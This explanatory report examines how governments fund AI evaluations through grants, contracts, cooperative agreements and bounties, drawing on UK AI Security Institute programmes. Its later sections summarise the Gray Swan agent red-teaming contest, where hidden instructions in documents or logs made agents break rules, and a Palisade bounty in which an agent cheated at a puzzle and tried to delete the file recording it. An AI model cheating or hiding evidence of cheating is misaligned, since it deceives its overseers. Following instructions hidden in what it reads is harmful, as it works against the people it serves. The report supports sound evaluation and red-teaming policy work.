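# Grants, procurement contracts, cooperative agreements and bounties for government-funded AI evaluation

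## The four funding instruments and what makes evaluations hard to buy

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Governments run some evaluations themselves and pay outside parties for others. The legal form of such a payment is called a funding instrument, and four are common. A grant supports the recipient's own project for a public purpose. A procurement contract buys specified goods or services for the government's own use. A cooperative agreement, a US form, is like a grant except that the agency expects to take a substantial part in the work. A bounty is a payment promised for any submission that meets published criteria.

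The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) has used bounties, contracts and grants. The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the EU's rules on general-purpose AI, has issued a tender, a formal call for suppliers to bid. The US standards institute, NIST, has used cooperative agreements. All these instruments are much older than AI safety testing, and none of them suits evaluations well.

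### What a government can order

The most tangible thing a government can order is a test suite, a reusable set of tasks with a scoring method. The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes a suite of more than 80 automated tests of cyber skills and a benchmark of 50 tasks related to whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. Another of the institute's suites began as a set of requests for help with crimes. Staff reworded the requests many times and tested them on a range of models, and a language model then graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal.

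A government can also order a test run, the service of applying tests to a particular model. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets out three tiers of testing effort. Light, automated testing takes a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Standard testing adds manual work and takes one to two weeks. The most intensive tier takes several weeks and involves full red-teaming, in which experts probe a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. It sometimes also includes a human uplift study, which compares people who use the model with people who have only existing tools such as web search.

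The threat model comes before either of these. It describes how someone might use an AI system to do harm and which abilities the system would need at each step. Without one, nobody knows what a high score means. The last kind of order is basic research, for instance into how to measure a model's abilities accurately. An agency can describe in a page a test that runs an existing suite on a named model, but it can't write a specification for a research finding. This difference strongly affects which instrument suits the job.

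### The legal tests

In the United States, the Federal Grant and Cooperative Agreement Act of 1977 governs the choice of instrument. It became law in February 1978 and is now a chapter of the U.S. Code, *Using Procurement Contracts and Grant and Cooperative Agreements* (2021). Its stated purposes include making agencies more disciplined in how they select instruments and defining the resulting relationships more clearly.

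Under the Act, the choice of instrument depends on who benefits and, for assistance, on how involved the agency expects to be. If the principal purpose is to acquire property or services for the direct benefit or use of the federal government, the agency must use a procurement contract. If the principal purpose is to transfer something of value so that the recipient can carry out a public purpose authorised by law, the award is a form of assistance. The agency must then use a cooperative agreement if it expects substantial involvement in the work, and a grant if it does not.

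As an exception to this rule, an agency may decide in a specific instance that a procurement contract is appropriate, whatever the principal purpose. The Act has no matching exception that would let an agency use a grant to make a purchase.

The first question is hard to answer for evaluations. An agency that orders a test suite to run on models itself is buying something for its own use, while one that wants universities and companies to have better test suites is supporting a public purpose. The same suite can easily serve both purposes. The AI Security Institute, for example, wrote its testing software, Inspect, for its own use and for other evaluators. An American agency in that position would have some room to decide which purpose was the principal one.

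According to *Grants/Contracts Differences*, from the US Department of Energy's science information office (OSTI), federal involvement in research is likely to be substantial when a federal employee actively assists, guides, coordinates or takes part in the project. Most often this means dividing resources between sub-projects or institutions, or helping to conduct the research. Normal oversight does not count. Colorado State University's *Federal Award Mechanisms* distinguishes grants from cooperative agreements by who writes the plan. Under a grant, the investigator supplies the idea, objectives and scope of work, whereas under a cooperative agreement the agency may fix the scope beforehand. Joshua Bruce and co-authors treat the funder's power over work in progress as the main difference between the two.

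OSTI points out that grantees, like contractors, still enter binding relationships with the government and must meet the conditions of their awards.

Bounties fall outside the Act's three categories. US agencies can instead rely on the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act of 2010, which lets agency heads run prize competitions. In ordinary contract law, a bounty is an offer to the public that a person accepts by doing what it describes, so the legal test is whether the submission meets the published terms. The English Court of Appeal used this reasoning in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893) to enforce a promise of £100 made in a newspaper advertisement.

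British and European law make a similar distinction between supporting work and buying it, but neither has a separate category for support in which the funder is heavily involved.

| Instrument | United States | Nearest UK category | Nearest EU category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Support for a public purpose, with no substantial agency involvement expected | Grant under Treasury and Cabinet Office rules | Grant: a contribution by way of donation, under the Financial Regulation |
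| Procurement contract | Acquisition for the government's direct benefit or use | Public contract: goods, services or works supplied for pecuniary interest, under the Procurement Act 2023 | Public contract: goods, services or works supplied for a price, under the Financial Regulation |
| Cooperative agreement | Support for a public purpose, with substantial agency involvement expected | None; a grant that reserves approvals for the funder comes closest | None; a grant that reserves approvals for the funder comes closest |
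| Bounty | Prize competition under the 2010 law | Public offer, binding once someone performs | Prize: a reward following a contest, under the Financial Regulation |

### Control, speed, intellectual property and independence

Four yardsticks bring out what is at stake in the choice.

Control has three parts. Decision rights are the funder's power to approve, redirect or stop work under way. Acceptance is the power to inspect the delivered work and refuse it. Termination is the power to end the arrangement. In OSTI's comparison of US awards, a grant requires best efforts, while a contract requires delivery. Failure to perform is a default under a contract but may be reasonable under a grant, since research sometimes fails. A grantee, unlike a contractor, may also walk away at any time.

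Speed means the number of days from the call for proposals to a signed award, and from the call to a usable result. The second figure matters more, but officials can overlook it when they count only their own paperwork. Procedure affects both figures. For example, losing bidders for a US contract can formally protest to the agency or to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, while grant applicants have no formal protest process.

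Intellectual property covers rights in what the recipient creates under the award (new intellectual property) and in what either party already owned (existing intellectual property). The recipient owns what it creates under a US grant, but the rights may pass to the government under a contract. For evaluations, the right to keep something secret can be worth more than the right to sell it.

An evaluator may depend on the government that pays it or on the developer whose model it tests. The AI Security Institute argues that third-party evaluators draw their legitimacy from having no conflicts of interest, including in the choice of which risks to test. A contractor may report honestly on a list of risks that someone else drew up, but whoever wrote the list is responsible for what it omits.

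### Quality is hard to verify on delivery

A department receives an evaluation as tasks, code and scores. It can count the tasks and run the code, but judging whether the work is any good is much harder.

Economists distinguish hidden effort from unverifiable quality. With hidden effort, the buyer cannot see how hard the supplier worked or infer it from the result alone. With unverifiable quality, the buyer may see that the work is poor but cannot prove it to a court, because no contract could define good work precisely enough. Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny based a well-known model of government contracting on unverifiable quality.

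Evaluations suffer from both problems, mainly because of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. Evaluators try different prompts, train the model further, give it tools and look for ways round its safeguards. A low score may therefore mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator gave up too early. The AI Security Institute describes how far evaluations can elicit a system's full capabilities as an open scientific question. A supplier that skimps on elicitation finishes sooner, spends less and reports a reassuringly low score.

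The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark gives an idea of how large the error can be. The ARC Prize Foundation, a private body, released it in March 2026. It consists of small puzzle games on a coloured grid, and players must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. It tests general reasoning rather than dangerous abilities, but few tests have such a full public record.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* described the effect of changing how the company's GPT-5.6 Sol model kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. With the changes, the model solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. These settings are part of the harness, which The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes as the software around a model that determines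 its tools, its memory between requests and how its context is managed.

The Foundation later ran OpenAI's next model under two harnesses and published every result in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves, while the adapted one preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra's best scores were 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on the adapted one. At low reasoning effort, it scored 17.5% on the standard harness, and that run cost $38,166, compared with $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7%. An evaluator could therefore have truthfully reported either 17.5% or 99.9% for the same model on the same games.

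In ARC Prize's view, one harness measures how models compare on equal terms, and the other measures how well a model does with its provider's own features. A government worried about what a determined criminal could get from a model would presumably want the higher score. It would have to say so before the work began, and in March 2026 hardly anyone would have known which settings to specify.

A specification can cover some aspects of quality. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation has ten members of the public try each game and considers it for inclusion only if at least two of them finish it. The Foundation also rejects levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts. A government could write similar rules into its acceptance terms. They would show that a test is solvable and not trivial, but not that a high score predicts real-world harm. That link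 is especially weak for dangerous abilities, because evaluators often have to test a harmless proxy for what they fear.

### Many tests lose value once public

If test questions appear on the web, they can end up in developers' training data, and scores then partly measure memorisation. The usual defence is a held-out test, which the evaluator keeps secret so that developers cannot train on it or tune their models to it.

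Hiding test questions is not enough if they closely resemble the published ones, as the earlier ARC benchmarks show. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number codes for colours (3 for green, 6 for magenta), although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark. The Foundation took this as strong evidence that its data was well represented in the model. It also believes that developers, deliberately or not, had trained models on large numbers of similar puzzles. Developers can generate these from the public examples without seeing the secret ones.

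The *ARC-AGI-3* benchmark has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which its designers deliberately made different from the public ones. Its official leaderboard never reports scores on the public set, where a program that replays human moves gets 100%. Using the private games gradually erodes their secrecy, because half of them are sent to commercial models through the developers' own systems, and the Foundation accepts a small risk of leakage each time.

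Another reason to keep safety evaluations secret is that a good test of whether a model can help with a biological attack contains information about biological attacks. The AI Security Institute does not publish the full scope of its methods, and its public agenda omits the details of its work on dual-use science.

These funding instruments are hard to reconcile with the need for secrecy. According to OSTI, US grants encourage publication and cannot fund classified work. Contracts may restrict publication, but the agency must publish its answers to bidders' questions about the call. An agency offering a bounty has to state the criteria before anyone starts. Secrecy also worsens the quality problem, because fewer people see the test and can find its faults.

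### Tests age fast

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. That spring, The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported an analysis in which two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, still scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on the adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on the adapted setup and scored 70.3% on the standard one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the standard setup with 81.2%. By the end of that month, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had quoted the researcher Samuel Albanie as saying the benchmark was dead.

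The scoring rule exaggerates the climb somewhat. For each completed level, the Foundation divides the number of actions in its human baseline by the number the model took, and squares the result. A model that takes 100 actions on a level where the human baseline is 10 scores (10/100)², or 1%. Models that scored near zero in March may therefore still have completed some levels. Even so, the rise from 0.50% to 70.3% on the standard setup in eight months is far larger than the scoring rule could explain, and it came on a test that its designers had worked hard to make last.

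A department that had issued a call for a test of this kind in March and taken delivery in November would have received a test on which models already scored close to the maximum. Such a test still has some use. If it measures a dangerous ability, the government needs to know that models now pass. But it can no longer give early warning, and it does little to distinguish one strong model from another. The Foundation already plans a successor, ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027.

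Buyers of evaluations therefore need upkeep as much as a finished product: new tasks, revised harnesses, and sometimes a change of subject halfway through. In OSTI's comparison, grants are easy to amend, while changes to a contract must meet strict standards. A contract can include options for further work, but someone has to anticipate that work at the start.

### Money does not buy access to an unreleased model

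A funding instrument pays for labour and tests. If a model is already on sale, it can also pay for use of the model, which cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 for each of ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra. It does not give anyone the right to test a model that the developer has not released.

Evaluators can get that access only if the developer grants it or the law requires it. The AI Security Institute tests models before release by working with the companies that make them. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act empowers the Commission to request access to a general-purpose model in order to evaluate it, although the Act's duties apply mainly to models that a provider has placed on the EU market.

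Evaluators may also have only partial access to a model. Extra training and the removal of safeguards can both reveal abilities that ordinary prompts miss, but evaluators usually need the developer's help to do either when the model is closed. ARC Prize could not see the reasoning that its adapted harness preserved for GPT-6 Astra, even though the model was on general sale.

A contract for a pre-release test run therefore depends on the model's developer, which is not a party to it. If the developer delays, the evaluator misses its deadline through no fault of its own. The government can reduce this risk by arranging access itself and paying the evaluator only for staff and tests. The evaluator's dependence on the developer is harder to remove, because an evaluator that wants early access to the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, regardless of who pays for the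 work.

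## Bounties and prizes in the UK institute's evaluation call and red-teaming challenge

In November 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute offered to pay members of the public to build tests of autonomous AI systems, which work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. It gave self-replication across the internet as an example of what a test might look for. The institute also asked for agent scaffolds, the tools, prompts and error handling that help a model finish a task. It wanted to buy or license good ones so that it would not underestimate the models it tested. Scaffolds do much the same job as the harnesses that changed GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3.

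Four months later the institute helped to fund a contest that paid for something different: evidence that an existing AI system had failed.

### From design to payment

The bounty had two stages. In the first, entrants submitted an evaluation design or a scaffold proposal. The institute extended the deadline from 30 November to 14 December because of "higher-than-expected interest". A member of its technical staff reviewed each design, and the institute promised replies between 15 December and 19 January.

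In the second stage, entrants built their tests. Those who reached this stage with an evaluation received £2,000 for computing costs and agreed a timetable with the institute, whose staff commented on the work in progress. The institute hoped most entrants would finish by 15 February 2025 and set a final deadline of 15 March, 129 days after its first public question session on 6 November.

The institute made the main payment at the end, and only for tests that met its criteria. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, with more for exceptional work. Those figures imply roughly 30 to 75 hours of work. The payout depended on "the development time required" as well as the judging criteria, so entrants could not count on being paid for more hours than the task needed.

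### A published standard in place of a specification

Entrants had a web page instead of the specification a contractor would have. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out the required and recommended contents of a submission.

A computer can check many of the compulsory items. The test must follow a template, run in the institute's testing software, Inspect, pass automated code checks and produce a score without human grading. Its author must supply a log in which a person or a frontier model completes at least one sample. The author must also run the test on a frontier model and read the logs for faults that would make the model look weaker than it is. One compulsory file holds notes for future maintainers, because the institute takes over maintaining every accepted test. Another contains a canary string, a unique run of characters that helps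 the institute later detect whether the test has leaked into training data.

The recommended items are better indicators of a test's quality, but they are much harder to check. A test should be difficult enough to last 12 to 24 months, a target that ARC-AGI-3 missed. It should measure one ability, without penalizing models for things such as formatting errors. The author should ask an expert how they would do the task, because experts often have tools that make it far easier, and an author unaware of them may badly misjudge its difficulty.

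A submission could therefore meet every compulsory requirement and still be poor, which is the problem of unverifiable quality again. The institute dealt with this by treating the standard as a minimum and having its staff decide how much a test was worth.

The review process kept tests secret better than most bounties can. Authors worked in a private copy of the institute's code repository and invited a reviewer into it. After approving a test, the institute added it to a private collection. Anyone could read what form a test should take without seeing the contents of any test. Authors still knew what their own tests contained, as did entrants whose designs the institute had turned down.

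The intellectual property terms determined what those people could do with their work. The call linked to these terms in a separate document, but there seems to be no readily available public copy. It is therefore unclear who owned a finished test, whether its author could also sell it to an AI company, and what rights the institute had in designs it rejected.

### No published results

The bounty's outcome is equally unclear. The AI Security Institute has said that its Systemic AI Safety grants, a separate programme, drew over 300 applications and led to 20 awards, but it appears to have published nothing similar for the bounty. There is no public count of designs, finished tests or payments, and no public account of whether the institute used what it bought.

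A £2.3 million contract may indicate the scale of the bounty. Contracts Finder (2025), a UK government register of contracts, shows that a company called Smarter Society was hired to administer a fund for external evaluations. The contract ran from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025. The notice does not mention the bounty, but the dates fit closely, as does the stated purpose of massively increasing the number of evaluations in the institute's suite. If the whole sum had gone to entrants at £15,000 a task, it would have paid for about 150 tasks. The notice does not separate the administrator's fee from the money for evaluations, so the real payout budget is unknown.

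In July 2025 the institute turned to an ordinary contract for evaluations of cyber and autonomous capabilities and received 18 tenders, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. It may have done so because the bounty had disappointed it, but it could also have liked the results and wanted a supplier that would stay on to maintain and extend them.

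### What an entrant could expect to earn

Only winners earn the advertised rate. Suppose a task takes 50 hours and the institute values it at £150 an hour, or £7,500 in total. With a 30% chance of acceptance, the expected payment is 0.3 × £7,500 = £2,250, or £45 for each hour worked. The 30% is an illustration, since the acceptance rate is not public.

A bounty's expected hourly pay is generally the advertised rate multiplied by the chance of success. A freelance engineer who can earn £90 an hour elsewhere would need a 60% chance of acceptance for a bounty advertised at £150 an hour to be worth entering, and a higher chance if they disliked risk.

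Splitting the work into two stages raises the entrant's expected hourly pay. Suppose the design takes 10 of the 50 hours, half of all designs pass, and 60% of the finished tests earn the bounty. The overall chance of success is still 30%, but half of the entrants stop after 10 hours, so the average entrant works 10 + (0.5 × 40) = 30 hours for the same expected £2,250, or £75 an hour. An entrant who has passed the first stage can expect £4,500 for 40 more hours, or £112.50 an hour.

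With 100 entrants and the same assumptions, the two arrangements compare as follows.

| | One stage | Two stages with £2,000 for compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tests built | 100 | 50 |
| Tests accepted | 30 | 30 |
| Hours worked by all entrants | 5,000 | 3,000 |
| Hours that earn nothing | 3,500 | 1,500 |
| Average pay per hour worked | £45 | £75 |
| Bounty payments | £225,000 | £225,000 |
| Compute payments | None | £100,000 |
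| Cost to the institute per accepted test, before staff time | £7,500 | £10,833 |

With two stages, the institute pays about £3,300 more for each accepted test and has to review work twice. But far fewer people spend a week or more on something the institute does not want, and it pays the computing bills that entrants would otherwise pay.

Even so, entrants carry most of the risk. If a test fails or staff think it is weak, the entrant is not paid for the work. The institute's main risk is that it receives too few good tests, because it cannot require anyone to finish one.

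This arrangement is likely to put off people who have to bill for their time, such as freelancers and small firms, and specialists with well-paid alternatives who are not confident of winning. A larger organisation can spread the risk by submitting several designs. Students, hobbyists and salaried researchers can accept losing, and people who overrate their chances will enter too. An institute looking for new talent might be happy with that mix, but the arrangement is poorly suited to recruiting experienced evaluation engineers.

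Entrants also had to learn the institute's methods in their own time. In *Getting started with model evaluations*, a blogger describes finding the programme two days before the deadline, with little experience of Inspect. The blogger installed the software, ran the example code and hit a usage limit on GPT-4 after 100 samples, and only later noticed that the first stage required only a design, not code. The post ends with the blogger unsure how large an evaluation had to be, and whether a few prompts that broke a model would be enough. One late starter's experience is weak evidence, and the institute had held two question sessions and put the recordings online, but a contractor could have settled those points in one conversation with the client.

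### Was it really a bounty?

In a pure bounty, the buyer waits for submissions without asking for plans first. The institute acted much like a client commissioning software from a freelancer. It chose which designs should go ahead, agreed delivery dates, commented on unfinished work, helped with costs and calculated pay by the hour.

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents and whose guidance the institute acknowledged, had earlier run a bounty for test tasks with a different design. It invited ideas, detailed specifications and finished tasks as separate kinds of contribution, so that someone with a good idea did not have to build the task.

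Some features of a bounty remained. Anyone could apply, entrants could drop out, and nobody was guaranteed payment for their labour. The £2,000 paid for computing but not for the author's time.

The arrangement was probably closest to an unpaid design competition followed by a small commission, paid only on success. These terms were unusually favourable to the institute. It had much of the control that a client has over a contractor, including the power to stop a project after the design stage, but it did not have to pay for honest work that fell short. It also said what it expected to pay but left the exact amount to its own assessment, so a disappointed entrant would probably have found it hard to claim a particular sum.

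### Paying people to break AI agents

The contest began on 8 March 2025, a week before the last bounty submissions were due, and ran until 6 April. Gray Swan, an AI security company, organised it as the Agent Red-Teaming Challenge. The UK institute was the main sponsor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also contributed to the $171,800 prize pool, although their models were among the targets.

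Entrants tried to make AI agents break the rules that governed their work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the 44 scenarios that the organisers wrote by hand. Each scenario had an agent with simulated tools, a forbidden act and a definition of success. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that must never reveal another patient's records. Others involved working towards a harmful goal, producing prohibited material or taking a prohibited action. The organisers released new scenarios in four waves, and 22 models played the agents under false names. Several of the models were not yet on sale, and prize money alone could not have secured access to them.

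According to the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, half of the pool ($86,000) went to the people with the most breaks (successful attacks). Repeating a break on the same model and scenario earned no extra points. Everyone with at least one break shared another $45,000 in proportion to their number of breaks. The rest was for the first person to break a model on every target in a wave ($25,800), examples of agents refusing harmless requests ($10,000) and newcomers' first breaks ($5,000). The ten best entrants also got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the institute.

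Most of the money was therefore awarded through a prize competition, in which entrants share a fixed pool. For example, a $15,000 portion of the pool would pay $5 per break if entrants found 3,000 breaks, but only $1 if they found 15,000. The sponsors knew their maximum bill before the contest began, unlike a company that promises a set sum for every valid software bug.

Judging had to be fast and was mostly automatic. For some scenarios, a short program checked whether the agent had used the forbidden tool. For others, three language models read the conversation and decided by majority vote. Entrants could appeal to a stronger model and, if that failed, to a person at the UK institute. The institute also helped calibrate the automated judges. Gray Swan announced on 2 April, during the final wave, that the US AI Safety Institute had joined as a co-judge.

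Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Entrants broke every model repeatedly and caused every forbidden behaviour. Attacks worked in 12.7% of sessions overall. The rate was 5.7% when entrants conversed directly with the agent and 27.1% when they hid instructions in material the agent would read, such as a document or a log file.

Gray Swan (2025) had earlier divided breaks by chats and published much lower rates, from 1.47% for the most robust model to 6.49% for the least. The two sets of numbers are not comparable, so a government that wants to quote a failure rate from such a contest needs to decide beforehand how to calculate it.

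Zou and colleagues found little relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. They also selected 4,700 attacks from the results as a benchmark and ran it on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. A single attempt produced violations on 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours, and for most models ten attempts produced violations on nearly all of them. The models date from the first half of 2025, so the exact percentages are now mainly of historical interest.

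The challenge's format has stayed useful for longer than its results. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, analysed a later Gray Swan contest with the UK institute and several developers. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 models and broke every model at least once. CAISI helped to design the analysis and was to receive data on the attacks for its own security tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds of a recurring Gray Swan contest between late 2025 and August 2026, built in partnership with the UK institute and its US counterpart. Repeating the contest helps to keep the tests from becoming outdated, because each round brings new models and new attacks.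 The prizes have also grown, and in October 2026 Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a $300,000 challenge.

### A built test and a found failure

Failures are easier to buy than tests. Another person can usually tell from the transcript, within minutes, whether the agent deleted a calendar or disclosed a medical record. The buyer may not know how good a test is until they have run it on many models.

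Contests also handle elicitation well. An entrant who gives up early earns nothing, whereas a contractor would still be paid, so contests reward persistence, which buyers find hard to observe.

The organisers paid little in prizes for that persistence, about $2.77 for each successful attack. The average participant made about 900 attempts, all by hand because the rules banned automation. If each attempt took one minute, participants worked 30,000 hours in total, and the prizes came to less than $6 an hour. Only 161 people won any cash, and the top ten took almost a third of the pool. The challenge cost the organisers more than the prizes, since they also had to write the scenarios, run the platform and pay for the models.

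If a contest finds no way to break a model, the model may still be unsafe, because entrants may not have tried the right attack or the prize may have been too small. Entrants also look only for failures in the scenarios the organisers set. Someone must first decide what counts as a failure and build the 44 scenarios, and a contest for breaks does not pay for that work. A bounty for tests, like the institute's, could in principle supply those scenarios. Attacks from a contest can also be used to build a test, as the benchmark of 4,700 attacks shows.

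Entrants can exploit gaps even in clear rules. In one scenario, they had to get the agent to write in French, which its instructions forbade. A participant asked it to repeat the word "week-end" 100 times, and the automated judge accepted this as French. Zou and colleagues used a stricter judge to filter the submissions for the benchmark, so a funder that offers bounties for failures still has to do some filtering.

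### The cost of sifting

Sifting submissions takes a lot of work when the criteria require subjective judgement. Palisade Research, a private AI safety organisation, ran a bounty from 5 August to 9 September 2025 for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues report in *Misalignment Bounty* (2025) that it received 295 submissions and rewarded nine. It paid one prize of $1,000, three of $500 and five of $250, or $3,750 in total.

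The top prize went to a scenario in which an agent had to solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between stacks, without writing a program. The agent wrote a program anyway. When the game detected this and created a file recording the cheating, the agent tried to delete the file.

Palisade automated as much of the process as it could. Entrants had to package each scenario in a container, a sealed software environment that runs the same way on any machine. The team ran an agent based on OpenAI's o3 in every container, then used a language model to check the logs for signs of real misbehaviour. People still had to analyse every example, because the eight criteria included novelty, plausibility, a threat that non-experts would understand and "viral potential".

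Turtayev and colleagues do not say how long the human reading took. If staff spent only 15 minutes on each submission, it would take about 74 hours and, at $50 an hour, cost roughly $3,700, as much as all the prizes together. At an hour each, it would cost four times as much as the prizes. The staff examined about 33 submissions for every one they rewarded.

The UK institute had good reason to ask for designs first. An engineer can read a design far more quickly than they can install, run and debug a finished test, so a rejection at that stage wastes less of everyone's time. But the institute asked its own technical staff, whom governments hire to test models, to read the designs. The hours they spend on weak designs add to the bounty's cost but do not appear in its prize budget.

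Palisade's entrants could also revise a scenario until an agent misbehaved. Turtayev and colleagues acknowledge that this differs from catching misbehaviour in ordinary use. The winning entries show that certain failures are possible, but the proportion of entries that won is not an estimate of how common those failures are.

### The early case for and against safety bounties

Rethink Priorities' *AI Safety Bounties*, which Patrick Levermore wrote between January and June 2023, set out arguments for and against rewarding members of the public who find problems in AI systems. Levermore found that only Twitter and OpenAI had tried such a scheme by then. Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* lists Rethink Priorities' UK company as the winner of the £5 million contract that followed the UK institute's bounty, so the publisher now has a stake in how the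 institute buys evaluations.

Levermore thought bounties worth trying. Outsiders are not employed by the company whose system they test, so they have less reason to go easy on it, and a large and varied crowd may notice things that a small team misses. Striking examples could persuade policymakers to take the risks seriously. Bounties could also uncover talented testers. The Gray Swan contest offered job interviews, which suggests that its organisers agreed. Levermore expected the value to lie in seeing which kinds of failure turned up most often, and did not expect much from any single submission.

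In cybersecurity, bounties look cheap largely because most participants earn nothing. HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, paid out about $50 a year per registered user, but fewer than 1% of its accounts had ever earned a cash reward.

OpenAI's 2022 feedback contest for ChatGPT attracted 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. One researcher told Levermore that none of the entries had taught the company anything valuable. The researcher mainly blamed the contest's design and suggested asking for several examples of one problem next time.

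Several of Levermore's objections concern what happens after someone finds a failure. A software company can often patch a bug within days, but a fault in an AI model may not be fixed until the next version. Organisers may also keep submissions private, so the public never sees warnings that people would otherwise have posted online. As models become more capable, searching for failures also becomes more dangerous, because a hunter might trigger real harm or teach others how to cause it. Levermore was unsure whether bounties would remain worthwhile at that point and recommended that organisers review the danger every year.

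The report's preferred scheme was for an independent body to define dangerous abilities precisely and pay anyone who showed that a model had them. Levermore estimated that a trial would need up to $500,000 in prizes and four months of staff time. Precise criteria mattered because, in the experience of people who had run AI prizes, skilled entrants avoid contests decided by the judges' preferences. On that view, the Gray Swan rules were well designed, but the UK institute's discretionary payouts were likely to deter some of the people it most wanted to attract.

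Adam Gleave, the head of the AI safety organisation FAR AI, suggested a variant. Bounty hunters would propose a problem they thought they could demonstrate, and the organiser would set a prize for demonstrating it before they started work. The institute's two-stage process is close to this, but the institute offered a prize range rather than a fixed sum.

Levermore also considered governments as organisers. They could make the results more credible and might win more trust from developers, but they would make coordination harder and probably know less about AI. The Gray Swan contest partly avoided these problems by having a specialist company run the platform and government staff serve as judges.

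Private programmes have become more common since then. OpenAI now has a standing bounty for safety flaws in its agents, and the journalist Tom Quinn reports that it pays up to $7,500, compared with up to $100,000 for conventional security flaws. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute have broadly welcomed such schemes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

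The danger Levermore foresaw has only a partial solution. In its evaluation standard, the institute tells authors to simulate unsafe actions or test harmless components of them. The agents in the Gray Swan contest used simulated tools, so a successful attack moved no real money and exposed no real patient. Simulation does not help when the information itself is dangerous. If a bounty rewarded people for getting a model to explain how to make a pathogen, the winning entry would be a hazard.

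## Procurement contracts at the UK AI Security Institute

On 12 December 2024, two days before the bounty's deadline for designs, the UK government signed a contract with Rethink Priorities for much the same kind of tests. Rethink Priorities is the research organisation that had published Levermore's report on bounties. The contract was for private "capture-the-flag" evaluations, security puzzles in which the player has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Human hackers train on such puzzles, and evaluators use them to measure how well an AI model can hack.

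The buyer was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), of which the institute is a directorate. Unlike the bounty's entrants, Rethink Priorities was promised payment before it wrote any puzzles, and DSIT had a legal right to receive the work.

### The order to Rethink Priorities

DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024) contains the main terms, including estimated first-year charges of £817,500. The form is dated 19 September 2024. The order formally started on 3 December, nine days before the two sides signed it on 12 December.

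A contract notice that seems to describe the same project, Stotles' *aisi dsit offensive cyber capability and agent safeguards measurement*, outlines the work. The supplier was to write non-public puzzles for particular skills and a sequence of exercises that simulates a complete attack. It was also to build scenarios that measure how easily an attacker can bypass an AI agent's safeguards.

DSIT monitored the work mainly through meetings. The two sides were to agree on a timetable at the start, but DSIT required weekly updates, especially in the early stages. These gave the institute's staff a chance to see puzzles while they were still easy to change.

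The order defines a critical failure as missing two agreed milestones or deliverables in one month. A supplier that missed one milestone every month would never commit a critical failure, although each late delivery would still breach the contract. DSIT also receives service credits, which are deductions from the price, when service is poor. The signed form should state the maximum deduction, but it still has the template's placeholder, "[Insert £value]".

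The order was due to run until 3 June 2025, but the delay in contracting had pushed part of the work into a financial year for which DSIT had no confirmed budget. A special term added late in the process let either party give one month's notice from 28 February and end the contract on 31 March, when the government's financial year ends.

Because of a delay in the paperwork, the supplier could count on only about four of the six months of work, and had to allow for losing the rest when hiring security engineers.

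### What the standard terms add

An order form is short because most of the legal terms are in other documents. DSIT placed this order through RM6200, a government purchasing system for AI services, and every order under RM6200 incorporates a common set of core terms. The Crown Prosecution Service's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2024), an unrelated consultancy order, reproduces the version of those terms that Rethink Priorities signed.

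Clause 3, on quality, requires the supplier to meet the specification, work to a professional standard, use reasonable skill and care, follow "Good Industry Practice" and deliver on the agreed dates. Late delivery of a service is a default, and the buyer may withhold payment for anything undelivered or only partly delivered. The supplier also gives a warranty of at least 90 days against "all obvious defects".

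The same clause binds the supplier to its own bid. For example, if a bidder promises that two outside experts will solve every puzzle before delivery, the buyer can enforce that promise. In the Rethink Priorities order, the bid ranks last among the contract documents, so the others override it where they conflict.

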